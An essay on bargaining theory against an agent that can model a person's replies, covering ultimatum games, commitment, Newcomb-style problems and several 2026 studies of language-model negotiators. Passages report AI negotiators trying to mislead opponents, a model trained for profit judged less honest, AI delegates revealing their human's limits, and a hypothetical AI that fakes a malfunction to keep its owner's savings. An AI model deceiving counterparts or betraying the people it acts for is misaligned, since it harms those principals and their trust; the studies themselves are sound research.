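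Competition protects people better than bluffing does. If a second modeller values Aruna's house at £65,000, the first has to pay at least that much to buy it, and knowing that she would take £50,000 doesn't help it. Zamir describes a version of the ultimatum game, played in four countries, with nine proposers and one responder. The responder ended up with the whole sum in every session.

### When both sides hide their limits

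In the ultimatum example, only the responder had private information. In most sales both sides do, and more deals fail as a result. Suppose a bicycle is worth between £0 and £100 to its owner, and between £0 and £100 to a buyer. Every amount is equally likely, and each person knows only their own figure. If a sale took place whenever the buyer valued the bicycle more, the average gain across all pairs, including those who don't trade, would be a sixth of the range, or £16.67.

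Now let each of them write down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the owner's, they trade halfway between the two. Both have a reason to shade their figures. An owner to whom the bicycle is worth $c$ does well to ask for $25 + \tfrac{2}{3}c$, and a buyer to whom it is worth $v$ does well to bid $8\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}v$, each of these being the best reply to the other. An owner with a value of £40 then asks for £51.67, a buyer with a value of £60 bids £48.33, and they lose a gain of £20. They trade only when

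$$v - c \ge 25.$$

The average gain falls to 9/64 of the range, or £14.06. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no procedure does better in this case if both sides are free to walk away and no outsider subsidises the trade. More generally, they showed that no such procedure can capture every gain when the two ranges of possible values overlap, so that neither side can be sure a worthwhile deal exists.

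The theorem doesn't apply to a modeller that knows the owner's value, because only the modeller's own value is still private. Whether the modeller profits depends on who makes the offer. The table gives the average gains over all pairs.

| Procedure | Buyer's gain | Owner's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary buyer makes the only offer | £8.33 | £4.17 | £12.50 |
| Both write down a price | £7.03 | £7.03 | £14.06 |
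| A modeller is the buyer and makes the only offer | £16.67 | £0 | £16.67 |
| A modeller is the buyer, but the owner makes the only offer | £4.17 | £8.33 | £12.50 |

In the last row, the modeller knows the lowest price the owner would accept, but it gains nothing from this because it can only accept or refuse the price she names. It can profit from its model only if it has some power over the terms, such as the ability to make a final offer.

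### War as a failed deal

James Fearon applied similar reasoning to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some division of the disputed territory that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that one reason states sometimes fail to find it is that each side has private information about its strength or its willingness to bear losses, and a reason to exaggerate them.

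Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. War would do damage worth 10 to the first state. It would do damage worth either 10 or 40 to the second, with equal probability, and the first doesn't know which. The second state will therefore settle for 40 if its damage would be 10, and for 10 if its damage would be 40. If the first state demands 60, it always gets it. If it demands 90, half the time it gets 90 and half the time it gets a war worth 40 to it, for an average of 65. So it demands 90 and accepts an even chance of war. The second state can't prevent this by announcing that its damage would be only 10, because it would announce the same thing if its damage would be 40.

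A modeller in the first state's position would demand 60 or 90, whichever the second state would accept, and so get 75 on average and never fight. But this assumes that the second state knows how strong the modeller is. Suppose the modeller would win four times in five, but the second state thinks the odds are even. If war would cost the second state 10, it expects 40 from fighting and won't settle for less. The modeller expects 70 from fighting, so it won't leave the second state more than 30. They therefore fight, even though the modeller knows exactly what its opponent thinks.

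To avoid the war, the modeller has to change its opponent's mind. Its model may identify which demonstration of strength would be convincing, but the modeller still has to give the demonstration, and Fearon notes that states may be reluctant to reveal military advantages they would lose by revealing. An agent can thus have nothing to learn from talking and still have something to tell. (Fearon also traces wars to agreements that one side would later have reason to break. That is a problem of commitment, and a better forecast of the other side's replies doesn't remove it.)

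### The price still depends on the person

Premise 2 is correct that the modeller can learn what a haggler tries to find out, which is the lowest price Aruna would accept for the house. But the modeller still has to pay that price to get the house.

Her wishes may even affect the price more than they did before. In the $10 example, an ignorant proposer offers $5 whether the responder's minimum is $3 or $4. A modeller pays the second person a dollar more. If Aruna finds another buyer who will give her £55,000, the modeller must raise its own offer by £5,000, without her having to mention the other buyer. The offers and counteroffers are redundant, but the motive for giving her terms she would accept is as strong as ever, for as long as she has something the modeller wants and can refuse to part with it. (This also suggests that she might gain from a settled policy of refusing low offers.)

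### Minimums that depend on how the offer was made

Experiments suggest that people set the minimum they will accept partly according to where an offer comes from. The arithmetic so far has assumed that this minimum is fixed.

In Sally Blount's *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995), responders stated the least they would accept out of $10. They required about $2.90 on average when the other player, who would keep the rest, chose the split. The average fell to about $2.10 when an uninvolved third party chose it and about $1.20 when it was set at random. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003), Alan Sanfey and colleagues found that people refused unfair offers more often when they believed another person had made them than when they believed a computer had.

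In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher used only human proposers and varied the alternative to an offer of 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. 44% of responders refused this offer when the proposer could have split the money evenly, but only 9% did when the proposer's only alternative was to keep all 10. The amounts were the same, so the responders must have been reacting to what the choice revealed about the proposer.

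These results don't settle how people would treat a modeller. A person might see it as a machine and accept a low offer as calmly as a bad roll of the dice. But a modeller resembles the proposers whom people punished most, because it had every other split available and studied the responder in order to pay them as little as possible.

Suppose a proposer offers a woman a share of $10 and gets nothing if she refuses. She would accept $3 from a proposer who knew nothing about her, but would demand $5 from one who had computed her minimum. A modeller that computes the $3 and offers it earns nothing, because it has predicted her reply to someone else's offer. If it can also predict how she responds to being modelled, it offers $5 and keeps $5, which is $2 less than an ignorant proposer who happened to offer $3 would have kept. The modeller could offer $3 and hide what it has done, but then its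 profit depends on her not finding out.

Resentment on this scale can cancel much of what a modeller gains. Return to the responders with minimums from $0 to $8, and suppose that each adds $r$ dollars on learning that the proposer has a model of them. Their minimums now run from $r$ to $8 + r$, and no deal is possible with anyone who demands more than $10. If $r$ is at least 2, the modeller earns on average

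$$\frac{(10 - r)^2}{16}.$$

At $r = 2$ that is $4, more than the ignorant proposer's $3.125. At $r = 3$ it is about $3.06, so the modeller would do better without its model, provided people knew it had none. The two are equal when $r$ is about $2.93. Blount's responders raised their minimums by about $1.70 when a self-interested person, rather than chance, determined the offer. That gives some idea of how large such effects can be, though she didn't test a proposer who knew anybody's minimum.

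People can also retaliate without refusing a deal. Rabin (1997), in *Bargaining Structure, Fairness, and Efficiency*, argues that a proposer who knows the responder's threshold will always get a deal in the ultimatum game, because a refusal would cost the proposer everything. Rabin then considers a game in which the responder can't refuse. The proposer either splits $20 evenly or keeps $18, and a responder who gets only $2 can spend 10 cents on sabotage that costs the proposer $3. An employee who can't turn down a bad contract but can work carelessly is in roughly this position. A selfish proposer takes the $18 knowing that sabotage will follow, because the remaining $15 is still more than the $10 from an even split. Although both have full information, they end up with only $16.90 of the original $20.

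A modeller free to choose any split would look for the lowest offer that prevents the sabotage. If the responder would hold back for $4, the modeller offers $4 and keeps $16. If she would hold back only for $6, it prefers to accept the sabotage. Knowing her replies prevents the failures that come from misjudging her, but not those that cost the modeller less than treating her fairly. In Aruna's case, she might still take the light bulbs if the buyer paid the bare minimum.

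### Whether language models exploit a known limit

All of this assumes that an agent that knows someone's limit will use it well. In 2026, researchers tested this assumption on language models by telling one bargainer the other's limit, which a modeller would have to work out.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports the most direct test. Pairs of AI agents bargained over groceries for up to six rounds. In each round, both sent a message and named a price, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. In some trials, only one side knew both reservation values. In theory, the informed side should take most of the surplus, but it got only 28% to 42% on average across the five models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It tended to move towards the ambitious price that its uninformed opponent had named.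 The informed agents also tried to mislead their opponents about their own reservation values, but gained little by it.

This weakness disappeared with training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues took a small model, Qwen3-8B, and rewarded it for its profit as a buyer that knew the seller's limit. The price it paid fell by about 45% of the surplus compared with the untrained model, and an AI judge rated it as less honest. With one of the two training methods, a model trained as a seller raised the average price above what the goods were worth to the untrained buyer. The original failure is therefore weak evidence of what an agent built to bargain would do.

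More complex negotiations have produced a similar failure. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. When the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, its score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, where 1 is its ideal deal, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller often described the buyer's priorities correctly in its written reasoning, but then used them to decide what to give away, without asking for enough in return. However, a ranked list contains much less information than a response function, and doesn't include the point at which the buyer would walk away.

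Some models bargain better when they are told a predictable opponent's position. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated bargainer that follows fixed rules, so they could calculate the best strategy against it. When told its reservation value, urgency and general stance, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 did about as well as the calculated strategy, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini hardly improved. But in further tests that exposed hidden information, even leading models closed only a limited part of the gap. The opponent's fixed habits may matter, since the agents in the grocery trials faced copies of themselves that could set an ambitious price and hold to it.

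The order of moves matters for language models as well. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten models bargain over a single good and, in some trials, told both sides each other's limits. When only one offer was possible (an ultimatum game), GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus in the deals they reached if they made the offer, and 0.4% if they responded. Human responders would have refused many of those offers. With six messages, the sellers' corresponding shares were 74.5% and 32.6%. When only one side knew both limits, it could still end up with less than its uninformed opponent if it moved second, as the owner-makes-the-offer row of the bicycle table would suggest.

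Disclosure also made some deals fail. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without discussion. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved about 95% of the possible gains when they knew only how the others ranked. When everyone knew everyone's exact limits, they achieved 64%, because sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and their prices no longer met. A modeller avoids this problem if it alone knows the limits and makes the final offer, but two modellers that know each other's limits may fail to reach a deal if each tries to take the whole surplus.

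An opponent can also learn a person's limit without modelling their brain. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 AI models as negotiators acting for a human, for instance in a refund dispute, and found that they revealed the human's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Once Liu's simulated opponent learns the limit, it offers exactly that and won't move, as a ruthless modeller might. Against this opponent, a simple rule-following negotiator kept 70% of the attainable surplus on average, but it kept none when Liu added one sentence in which it stated its limit.

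## Why being predictable can be an advantage

So far the modeller has profited by making a final offer that the human could only accept or refuse. If the human can instead commit to a demand of her own, a modeller that predicts it perfectly may have no better option than to accept it.

### Binding oneself

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, the seller would take $16,000, and both of them know this. The buyer can declare that he won't go above $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay more rather than lose the house. Schelling suggested that the buyer make an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. Because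 he would now refuse any price above $16,000, the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

Aruna can do the same to a modeller. Her house is worth £50,000 to her and £70,000 to the modeller, which would ordinarily offer her £50,001. But suppose she has a contract to pay a friend £20,000 if she ever sells for less than £65,000. A sale at £64,000 would leave her with £44,000, so she would refuse it. The modeller predicts that she would refuse anything under £65,000, so its best option is to offer £65,000. An ordinary buyer might suspect that she had invented the contract, and she would have to prove it was real, but the modeller already knows what she would do.

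### An omniscient driver

The political scientist Steven Brams studied what happens to a player who always knows what the other will do. One of his examples is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or drive on. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the person's ranking first and the modeller's second.

| | Modeller swerves | Modeller drives straight |
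|---|---|---|
| Person swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Person drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the person knows that the modeller will foresee her choice. If she swerves, it will drive straight, and she will get 2. If she drives straight, it will swerve, because swerving gets it 2 and crashing gets it 1, and she will get 4. She therefore drives straight. The modeller foresees this, but its best response is still to swerve. Brams called this the paradox of omniscience in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983).

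In Chicken, being predictable helps the human only if the modeller foresees her choice and she knows that it does. If she didn't know, she might swerve out of caution, and the modeller would then drive straight and get its best outcome. The modeller is therefore better off keeping its model secret.

The paradox is also fairly rare. There are 78 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams found that in six of them, including Chicken, the omniscient player gets an inferior outcome while the other player gets their best. In two more, both players miss an outcome that both would prefer. Suppose, for instance, that Aruna can open her financial records to the buyer or keep them closed. Opening them would allow an honest deal, which is her first choice and the buyer's second, but it would also let the buyer cheat her, which is the buyer's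 first choice. She foresees the cheating and keeps the records closed, and they settle for a deal that both rank below the honest one.

Brams's solution was to let the players move again after their first choices. In Chicken, a modeller that had swerved could go back to driving straight, which would give both players their worst outcome, and wait for the person to swerve. Real drivers can't undo a crash, but bargainers can sometimes resume after talks fail, as when a buyer walks away and the seller telephones a week later. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player chooses only once. He concludes that omniscience is an asset in some games and a liability in others.

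A house sale allows many later moves, so Aruna keeps her advantage only if she would hold out longer than the modeller. If she would phone after a week, the modeller knows that too and can safely walk away. In *Superior Beings*, Brams described his results as conceptual guides without empirical support. They show that a perfect forecast can hurt the forecaster, but not how often it would.

### Nine dollars to one

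A game with money makes the loss easier to measure. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe one in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* and credit it to Vladimir Slepnev. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything.

The human doesn't know how the agent works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, it will foresee this and write 1, since 1 is the most it can then get. So she writes 9, and the agent writes 1. She doesn't demand all 10 because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write a number low enough for her to get the 10. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent.

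A contributor to an online discussion of this game, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued that the human's predictability acts as a binding commitment, even though she makes no bet and signs no contract, because the agent sees no chance that she will back down. Another pointed out that the result would be the same if she showed her number and left the room. A third observed that a car with a rock on its accelerator would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken.

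The human can profit even if the agent's forecasts are often wrong. Suppose it foresees a demand of 9 with probability $p$ and otherwise writes 5. By writing 9 she gets $9p$ dollars on average, and by writing 5 she gets $5 for certain. The higher demand pays if

$$p > \tfrac{5}{9},$$

or about 56%. The poster who opened the discussion worked through a smaller version, with numbers from 0 to 3, and found that demanding 2 beats demanding 1 whenever the predictor is right more than half the time.

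A related puzzle, agent simulates predictor, builds on Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one holding $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box; otherwise, the closed box is empty. Agents who reliably take just the closed box get the million.

An agent with enough computing power can simulate the predictor and find out what is in the closed box before choosing. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes brings it $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it can follow this simple reasoning, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a weaker agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have got $1 million.

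The damage is avoidable. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes two formal cases in which the agent and the predictor have different kinds of predictive power. In one, the agent takes only the closed box, and for the right reasons. The powerful agent needs to choose as if it had not looked, and the predictor needs to be able to tell that it will.

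### Reacting to a move or setting a policy

In the ultimatum game a modeller can hold each person to their minimum, and in Slepnev's game it gets a dollar, though its forecasts are perfect in both. The results differ because of whose conduct is already fixed when the other side chooses. A responder in the ultimatum game has a fixed response function, and the modeller picks the offer that does best against it. In Slepnev's game the modeller is the one with a fixed response function. If the human writes $h$, it writes $10 - h$, and she picks the number that does best against that. She has in effect modelled the modeller, and she needed to know only one thing about it. (A theorem about games in which one player can simulate the other for free makes the same point in general form.)

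To avoid this position, the modeller has to adopt a different policy for responding to the human's number before she chooses it. The modeller knows how she would respond to any message, so it can work out what number she would write if it announced each possible policy. The table shows how much the outcome depends on who adapts to whom.

| Who fixes a number | Human gets | Modeller gets |
|---|---|---|
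| The human fixes 9 and the modeller adapts | $9 | $1 |
| The modeller fixes 9 and the human adapts | $1 | $9 |
| The modeller fixes 5 and the human adapts | $5 | $5 |
| Both fix 9 | $0 | $0 |

Fixing 5 amounts to refusing every demand above 5. This is less greedy than fixing 9 and easier to defend, because a human who might ruin a deal that leaves her $1 has much less reason to ruin one that gives her $5.

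A flat refusal is harsh on honest disagreement, though. If the human sincerely thinks that 6 is her fair share, both sides get nothing. Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game* (2016), proposes a gentler policy for bargainers who can predict each other. A bargainer who faces an excessive demand agrees to it some of the time, but too rarely for the demand to be worth making. In Slepnev's game, the modeller would make room for a demand $h$ above 5 with a probability $f$ such that

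$$h f < 5.$$

| Human's demand | Modeller must agree less often than | Modeller's average gain at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83.3% | $3.33 |
| 7 | 71.4% | $2.14 |
| 8 | 62.5% | $1.25 |
| 9 | 55.6% | $0.56 |

If the human demands 9, Yudkowsky's scheme has the modeller give way at most 55% of the time. At 55%, she gets $4.95 on average, five cents less than she would get by writing 5. For her, this modeller is no better than one that always gives way but foresees her demand only 55% of the time. If she sincerely believes 6 is fair, most deals still go through. Yudkowsky accepts that some will fail so that nobody has a reason to exaggerate what they think is fair. He presents the scheme as an informal suggestion and writes that nobody has derived a solution from first principles.

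The policy works only if the human takes it into account. Slepnev's human has only heard that her opponent predicts well. If she writes 9 for that reason and the modeller refuses, it loses the dollar it could have had by writing 1. An agent that considers only this game, and sees that no policy it adopts will change her number, does best to write 1. The agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe also writes 1, even though it follows updateless decision theory, a proposed rule under which an agent adopts whatever policy would have looked best before it observed anything.

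If the modeller expects to meet other people, refusing may be worth the dollar. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an example of a policy that loses on some occasions but does better overall. Alice holds a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. If Bob thinks the card is high with probability $p$, she loses $p^2$ dollars, so she would like to show a low card and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high and she loses a dollar whenever she holds one, or 50 cents on average. If she visibly commits to hiding every card, Bob's estimate stays at one half and she loses 25 cents each time. She has to accept that loss even when her card is low, just as a modeller that refuses a demand of 9 has to give up a dollar. Choosing such policies in advance is difficult because an agent must be able to foresee all the situations it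 may meet.

Aruna is also badly placed to verify the modeller's policy, although it can see her commitments. A modeller that deals with many people has one good remedy, a public record. Schelling noted that a union with many other employers to face can stake its reputation on a wage demand, while an employer with one plant and one union cannot. Similarly, a modeller that buys a thousand houses a year can tell Aruna that if it gave way to her, it would have to give way to everyone. Aruna can't make the same argument, because she has one house to sell and no reputation to protect.

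### Racing to commit

If the first side to commit wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. Schelling imagined a society in which anyone can make an offer final by adding "cross my heart". There, when two people bargain face to face and know each other's limits, whoever speaks first gets nearly everything. When they bargain by post, each may sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives, and if the offers are incompatible, there is no sale. Writers on AI call this problem a commitment race.

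Slepnev's game gives an idea of the cost. Suppose each side must decide, without knowing what the other has done, whether to fix a demand of 9 or to stay flexible. If only one side fixes 9, it gets $9 and the other gets $1. If neither does, they get $5 each, and if both do, they get nothing. Let $q$ be the probability that the other side has fixed 9. Fixing 9 then brings $9(1-q)$ on average, while staying flexible brings $q + 5(1-q)$. The two are equal at

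$$q = 0.8.$$

So if both sides are equally placed and each commits 80% of the time, neither can do better by changing its strategy. They then end with nothing in 64% of games and average $1.80 each, compared with $5 each if both stayed flexible. This is only one equilibrium of the game, and a shared sense of fairness could lead to a better one, but two sides can end up here without either making a mistake.

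Better prediction doesn't obviously stop the race to commit first. A side that learns of the other's commitment before making its own will give way, so each gains by committing before it finds out. Schelling observed that a bargainer has an advantage if others know that messages can't reach him, because nobody can deter him. A modeller is in the opposite position, since it learns the human's commitments whenever it consults its model. To win, it would have to fix its demand before consulting the model, and then convince her that it had. If she doesn't believe it, she commits to demanding 9 too, and neither gets anything.

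Refusing unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness isn't a complete answer either. It deters opponents who consider how the other side will respond before choosing a demand, but not those who have concluded that most people give in to unchangeable demands and so make one without considering the response.

### Whether a person can hold firm

All this assumes that Aruna can really commit herself. Suppose she announces that she will take nothing below £65,000, but would sign at £50,001 if the buyer started to leave. This bluff might work on Mohan, but a buyer that can model her brain would see that she would sign, so it would offer £50,001 and start to leave.

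Sincere resolve is better than a bluff, but the modeller can look for a way to undo it. Schelling described how negotiators release opponents from their commitments by persuading them that they were never committed, or that a small concession is consistent with their principles. An ordinary negotiator has to guess which argument will work. A modeller can test thousands on its model and use the best one, so Aruna's resolve protects her only if it would survive every message the modeller could send. Schelling also pointed out that it is hard to stand firm on a wage of $2.07½ when $2.02¼ is so close, and that round numbers and principles are easier to hold to. If Aruna would accept £64,900 instead of £65,000, the modeller will find the exact lowest figure she would accept.

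A contract doesn't depend on Aruna's mood, but someone else may be able to cancel it. Her friend will collect £20,000 only if she sells for less than £65,000, which she will not do while the contract stands. The friend therefore expects nothing from it, and might tear it up if the modeller offered £100. Schelling saw this weakness in his own example, and suggested making the same bet with many people, or with a hypothetical institution whose business would depend on never renegotiating such contracts.

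Delegates can be firmer still. One of Schelling's buyers is an agent whose board has authorised him to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. He also noted that a Yale rule protected instructors by denying them the power to change a grade once they had recorded it. Aruna could give a solicitor, or a piece of software, fixed instructions to sell at £65,000 or not at all, and then go somewhere without a telephone. The modeller's knowledge of her brain would then be of little use, because no message it composed would reach her. A delegate that knows only the £65,000 figure also cannot make the mistake of Liu's AI negotiators and reveal a lower limit.

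Firmness is still risky for Aruna, because she doesn't know what the house is worth to the modeller. If the modeller would pay no more than £62,000, her instructions prevent a sale that would have left her better off. Like the bicycle owner who makes the only offer to a modeller, she gets better terms when a deal goes through, but some deals fail.

An agent loses less by resisting threats than by insisting on a high price. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who can perfectly predict an AI that trades shares, and who has written a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The researcher will release it only if sure that the AI would pay $100 million to stop it. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so an AI that makes the best of each situation as it arises will pay. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the AI would refuse, the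 researcher never releases it, so the AI loses nothing by being willing to refuse.

People may have something like this willingness by temperament. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can serve as commitments. In his example, Jones wants to steal Smith's $200 briefcase, and Smith would lose $300 in earnings by going to court to recover it. If Smith cares only about money, he won't sue, and Jones can safely steal the briefcase. But if the theft would enrage Smith so much that he would sue at a loss, and Jones knows this, Jones leaves it alone. Schelling had also observed, in the 1956 essay, that a man who threatens to stab himself on a porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. In *The Art of Commitment* he wrote that it doesn't always help to be, or to seem, rational and cool-headed.

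Anger deters people only if they recognise it in advance. Frank thought that blushes, tones of voice and facial expressions provide some evidence of it, because they are hard to fake. A modeller doesn't need this evidence, because it can tell whether someone would really sue or only shout about it. A genuinely proud person therefore benefits from being modelled, while someone who is pretending loses out.

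This difference shows in how people respond to unfair splits of $10. According to figures that Yudkowsky cites, 96% of people accept $5, 79% accept $4, 45% accept $3, 27% accept $2 and 20% accept $1. An ordinary proposer therefore does best to offer everyone $5, and keeps $4.80 on average. But suppose that each person has a fixed minimum, in whole dollars, and that the percentages reflect how common each minimum is. A modeller would offer $1 to the fifth of people who would take it and $4 or $5 to those who would refuse less, and would keep about $6.50 on average. People who would refuse low offers therefore protect those who would accept them only when the proposer can't tell the two groups apart.

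A modeller can also look for ways to make a low offer without hurting a person's pride. In Blount's experiment, people accepted much less when they thought chance had set the split, so it might find a way of presenting £50,001 that doesn't make Aruna angry. Her temper protects her fully only if any low offer would make her angry, however tactfully it was presented.

A further question is whether the modeller should give way to a temper it can't get around. Yudkowsky argues that a bargainer shouldn't reliably give $9 out of $10 to a robot whose designer programmed it to refuse anything less, because that would encourage people to build such robots. But nobody should turn down a field's harvest because it seems unfairly small, since accepting it won't make later harvests smaller. Aruna's temper falls between these cases. She didn't acquire it to get a better price for her house, but if Frank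 is right, people have tempers like hers partly because others have given way to them. A modeller that gave way to her would pay the extra £15,000 and add a little to the reasons for having such a temper, while one that refused would lose the house.

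## Promises, trust and one-sided prediction

In many deals, one side has to act first and rely on the other to act later, unlike in a cash sale completed on the spot. These deals fall through if the first side expects a betrayal. An agent that can tell who will keep a promise can make deals that others would have to turn down, and the person it deals with may gain as much as the agent does.

### The driver and the traveller

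Derek Parfit gave the standard example, known as Parfit's hitchhiker, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and the only other driver for miles could take him home. The man can't pay now, so he promises to pay the driver a reward when they arrive. Once he is home, paying will do him no good. If he cares only about himself, he won't pay, and because he is a hopeless liar, the driver can tell and leaves him in the desert.

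Say the reward is $100 and the detour costs the driver $20. A traveller who really would pay survives and pays $100, and the driver makes $80. A driver who couldn't tell honest travellers from dishonest ones might leave them all behind.

The driver still has to speak to the traveller. A model might show that the traveller would pay $100 if he had agreed to, but would otherwise treat the lift as a favour and pay nothing. He hasn't promised anything until the driver has named a price and he has accepted it. Premise 2 fails here, because the driver needs the traveller's actual agreement even if the driver can predict every word of it.

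Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, has a similar structure. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind the $1,000 in an open box. Leaving the $1,000 is like paying the driver, because the agent gives up money after the predictor has already acted. Some philosophers conclude that the agent should take only the closed box. Others reply that it should take both, because its choice can no longer change what the closed box contains.

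The predictor doesn't have to be good at its job. If it is right with probability $p$, taking one box brings $1{,}000{,}000p$ dollars on average, and taking both brings $1{,}000{,}000(1-p) + 1{,}000$. The first is larger when

$$p > 0.5005.$$

Such a low figure is enough because the agent gives up only $1,000 for a better chance of $1 million. The comparison between what an agent loses by being honest and what it gains by being trusted will matter again when Aruna has to judge the modeller.

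### Paying to look

In most writing on Newcomb's problem, the predictor follows a fixed rule. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, made the predictor a player with interests of its own, which decides whether a prediction is worth its price. In their simulation games, one player (the simulator) has an extra action. It can pay a cost $c$ to learn what the other player is about to do, and then make its best reply. If the other player's action is $b$, simulating is worth

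$$\max_a u(a,b) - c,$$

where $u(a,b)$ is what the simulator would get from its own action $a$. The other player doesn't know whether the simulator has looked.

In the main example, Alice is considering letting an AI owned by a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. If it defects, it pretends to malfunction and Bobble keeps the whole $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI's code in isolation and find out which it will do. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

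| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the programmer, Alice walks out, because Bobble would gain by defecting whenever she trusted it. With the programmer, an arrangement in which she always checks and Bobble always cooperates would not last. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would stop checking to save the $7,000, and Bobble would then gain by defecting.

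The two temptations balance when each side is unpredictable to the right degree. Checking saves Alice $100,000 whenever the AI, Bobble, would have defected, so it is worth exactly $7,000 to her if Bobble defects 7% of the time. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating, whether or not she checks. By defecting it earns $150,000 if she trusts it blindly and nothing if she checks, which also averages $25,000 if she trusts it blindly one time in six. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, compared with nothing for either if she walks out.

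If checking cost $1,000, Bobble would steal only 1% of the time, but Alice would still check five times in six. She has to check often enough to keep Bobble indifferent between honesty and theft, and Bobble's earnings don't depend on what the programmer charges her. Cheaper prediction therefore makes the predicted side more honest without making the predictor check more often. If checking cost $20,000, Alice's gain would disappear.

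Distrust can also persist. If Alice expects the AI to defect more than 72% of the time, a $7,000 check isn't worth buying, so she walks out and never learns whether she was right.

Kovařík and colleagues studied games where the only obstacle to a better outcome is that the simulator can't trust the other player. In these games, both sides would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the other player could bind itself to an action. Setting aside certain ties, they proved that simulation adds an equilibrium that both sides prefer to all the existing ones, as long as simulating takes few enough resources.

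A modeller that already has a model of Aruna pays almost nothing to consult it. In the extreme case, where someone subsidises simulation so that its cost is below zero, the simulator always looks. Kovařík and colleagues showed that the simulated player then becomes the first mover, as if she had chosen openly and let the simulator react. In the trust game, this makes the AI perfectly honest, since Alice would see any plan to defect. In Slepnev's game it lets the human write 9. The same theorem thus covers a case where prediction helps both sides and one where it costs the predictor $8 of a possible $9. (It assumes that the simulator always makes its best reply to what it learns, so it doesn't apply to a modeller that fixes a policy before looking.)

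### When looking does harm

Simulation can hurt the simulator even if it is free and voluntary. In one of the paper's examples, the simulated player has an option that is best for her whatever the other side does. Without simulation, she takes it, and the simulator gets 2 while she gets 1. If the simulator can simulate her, she may choose her other option instead, expecting it to see this and adapt. The simulator then gets 1 and she gets 2. An omniscient driver has the same problem in Chicken.

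In games of pure conflict, simulation can only help the simulator. For instance, two players might each pick a whole number from 1 to 10, with the simulator winning a dollar if the numbers match and losing a dollar if they don't. If the simulator has to guess, it loses 80 cents a game on average, but if it can predict the other player's number, it wins a dollar every time.

Simulation can also leave both sides worse off. Suppose two business partners can start a company worth 100 to each of them. One will keep her share in an account with a four-letter password. The other could try to steal it, but there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to prison, so he doesn't try. If he can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to join the company, so neither gets the 100. Aruna may have the same reason to avoid a modeller that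 offers her excellent terms, because an agent that can predict her replies in detail can probably predict her passwords too.

Some deals are possible only if prediction takes some effort, but not too much. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which one player can simulate the other. The outcome is unfair to the simulating player if it never simulates, and to the other player if it always does. Either can refuse to play, so they cooperate only when simulation takes enough effort that the first player does it only occasionally. An agent that always had an effortless model of everyone it met could not find a partner for such a game.

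### A person who rolls dice

In all these games, looking reveals exactly what the other player will do, even if she plans to leave it to chance. A model of Aruna's brain might reveal less. If she decides by rolling a die, the model can show what she will do for each number, but not which number will come up, because that information isn't in her brain.

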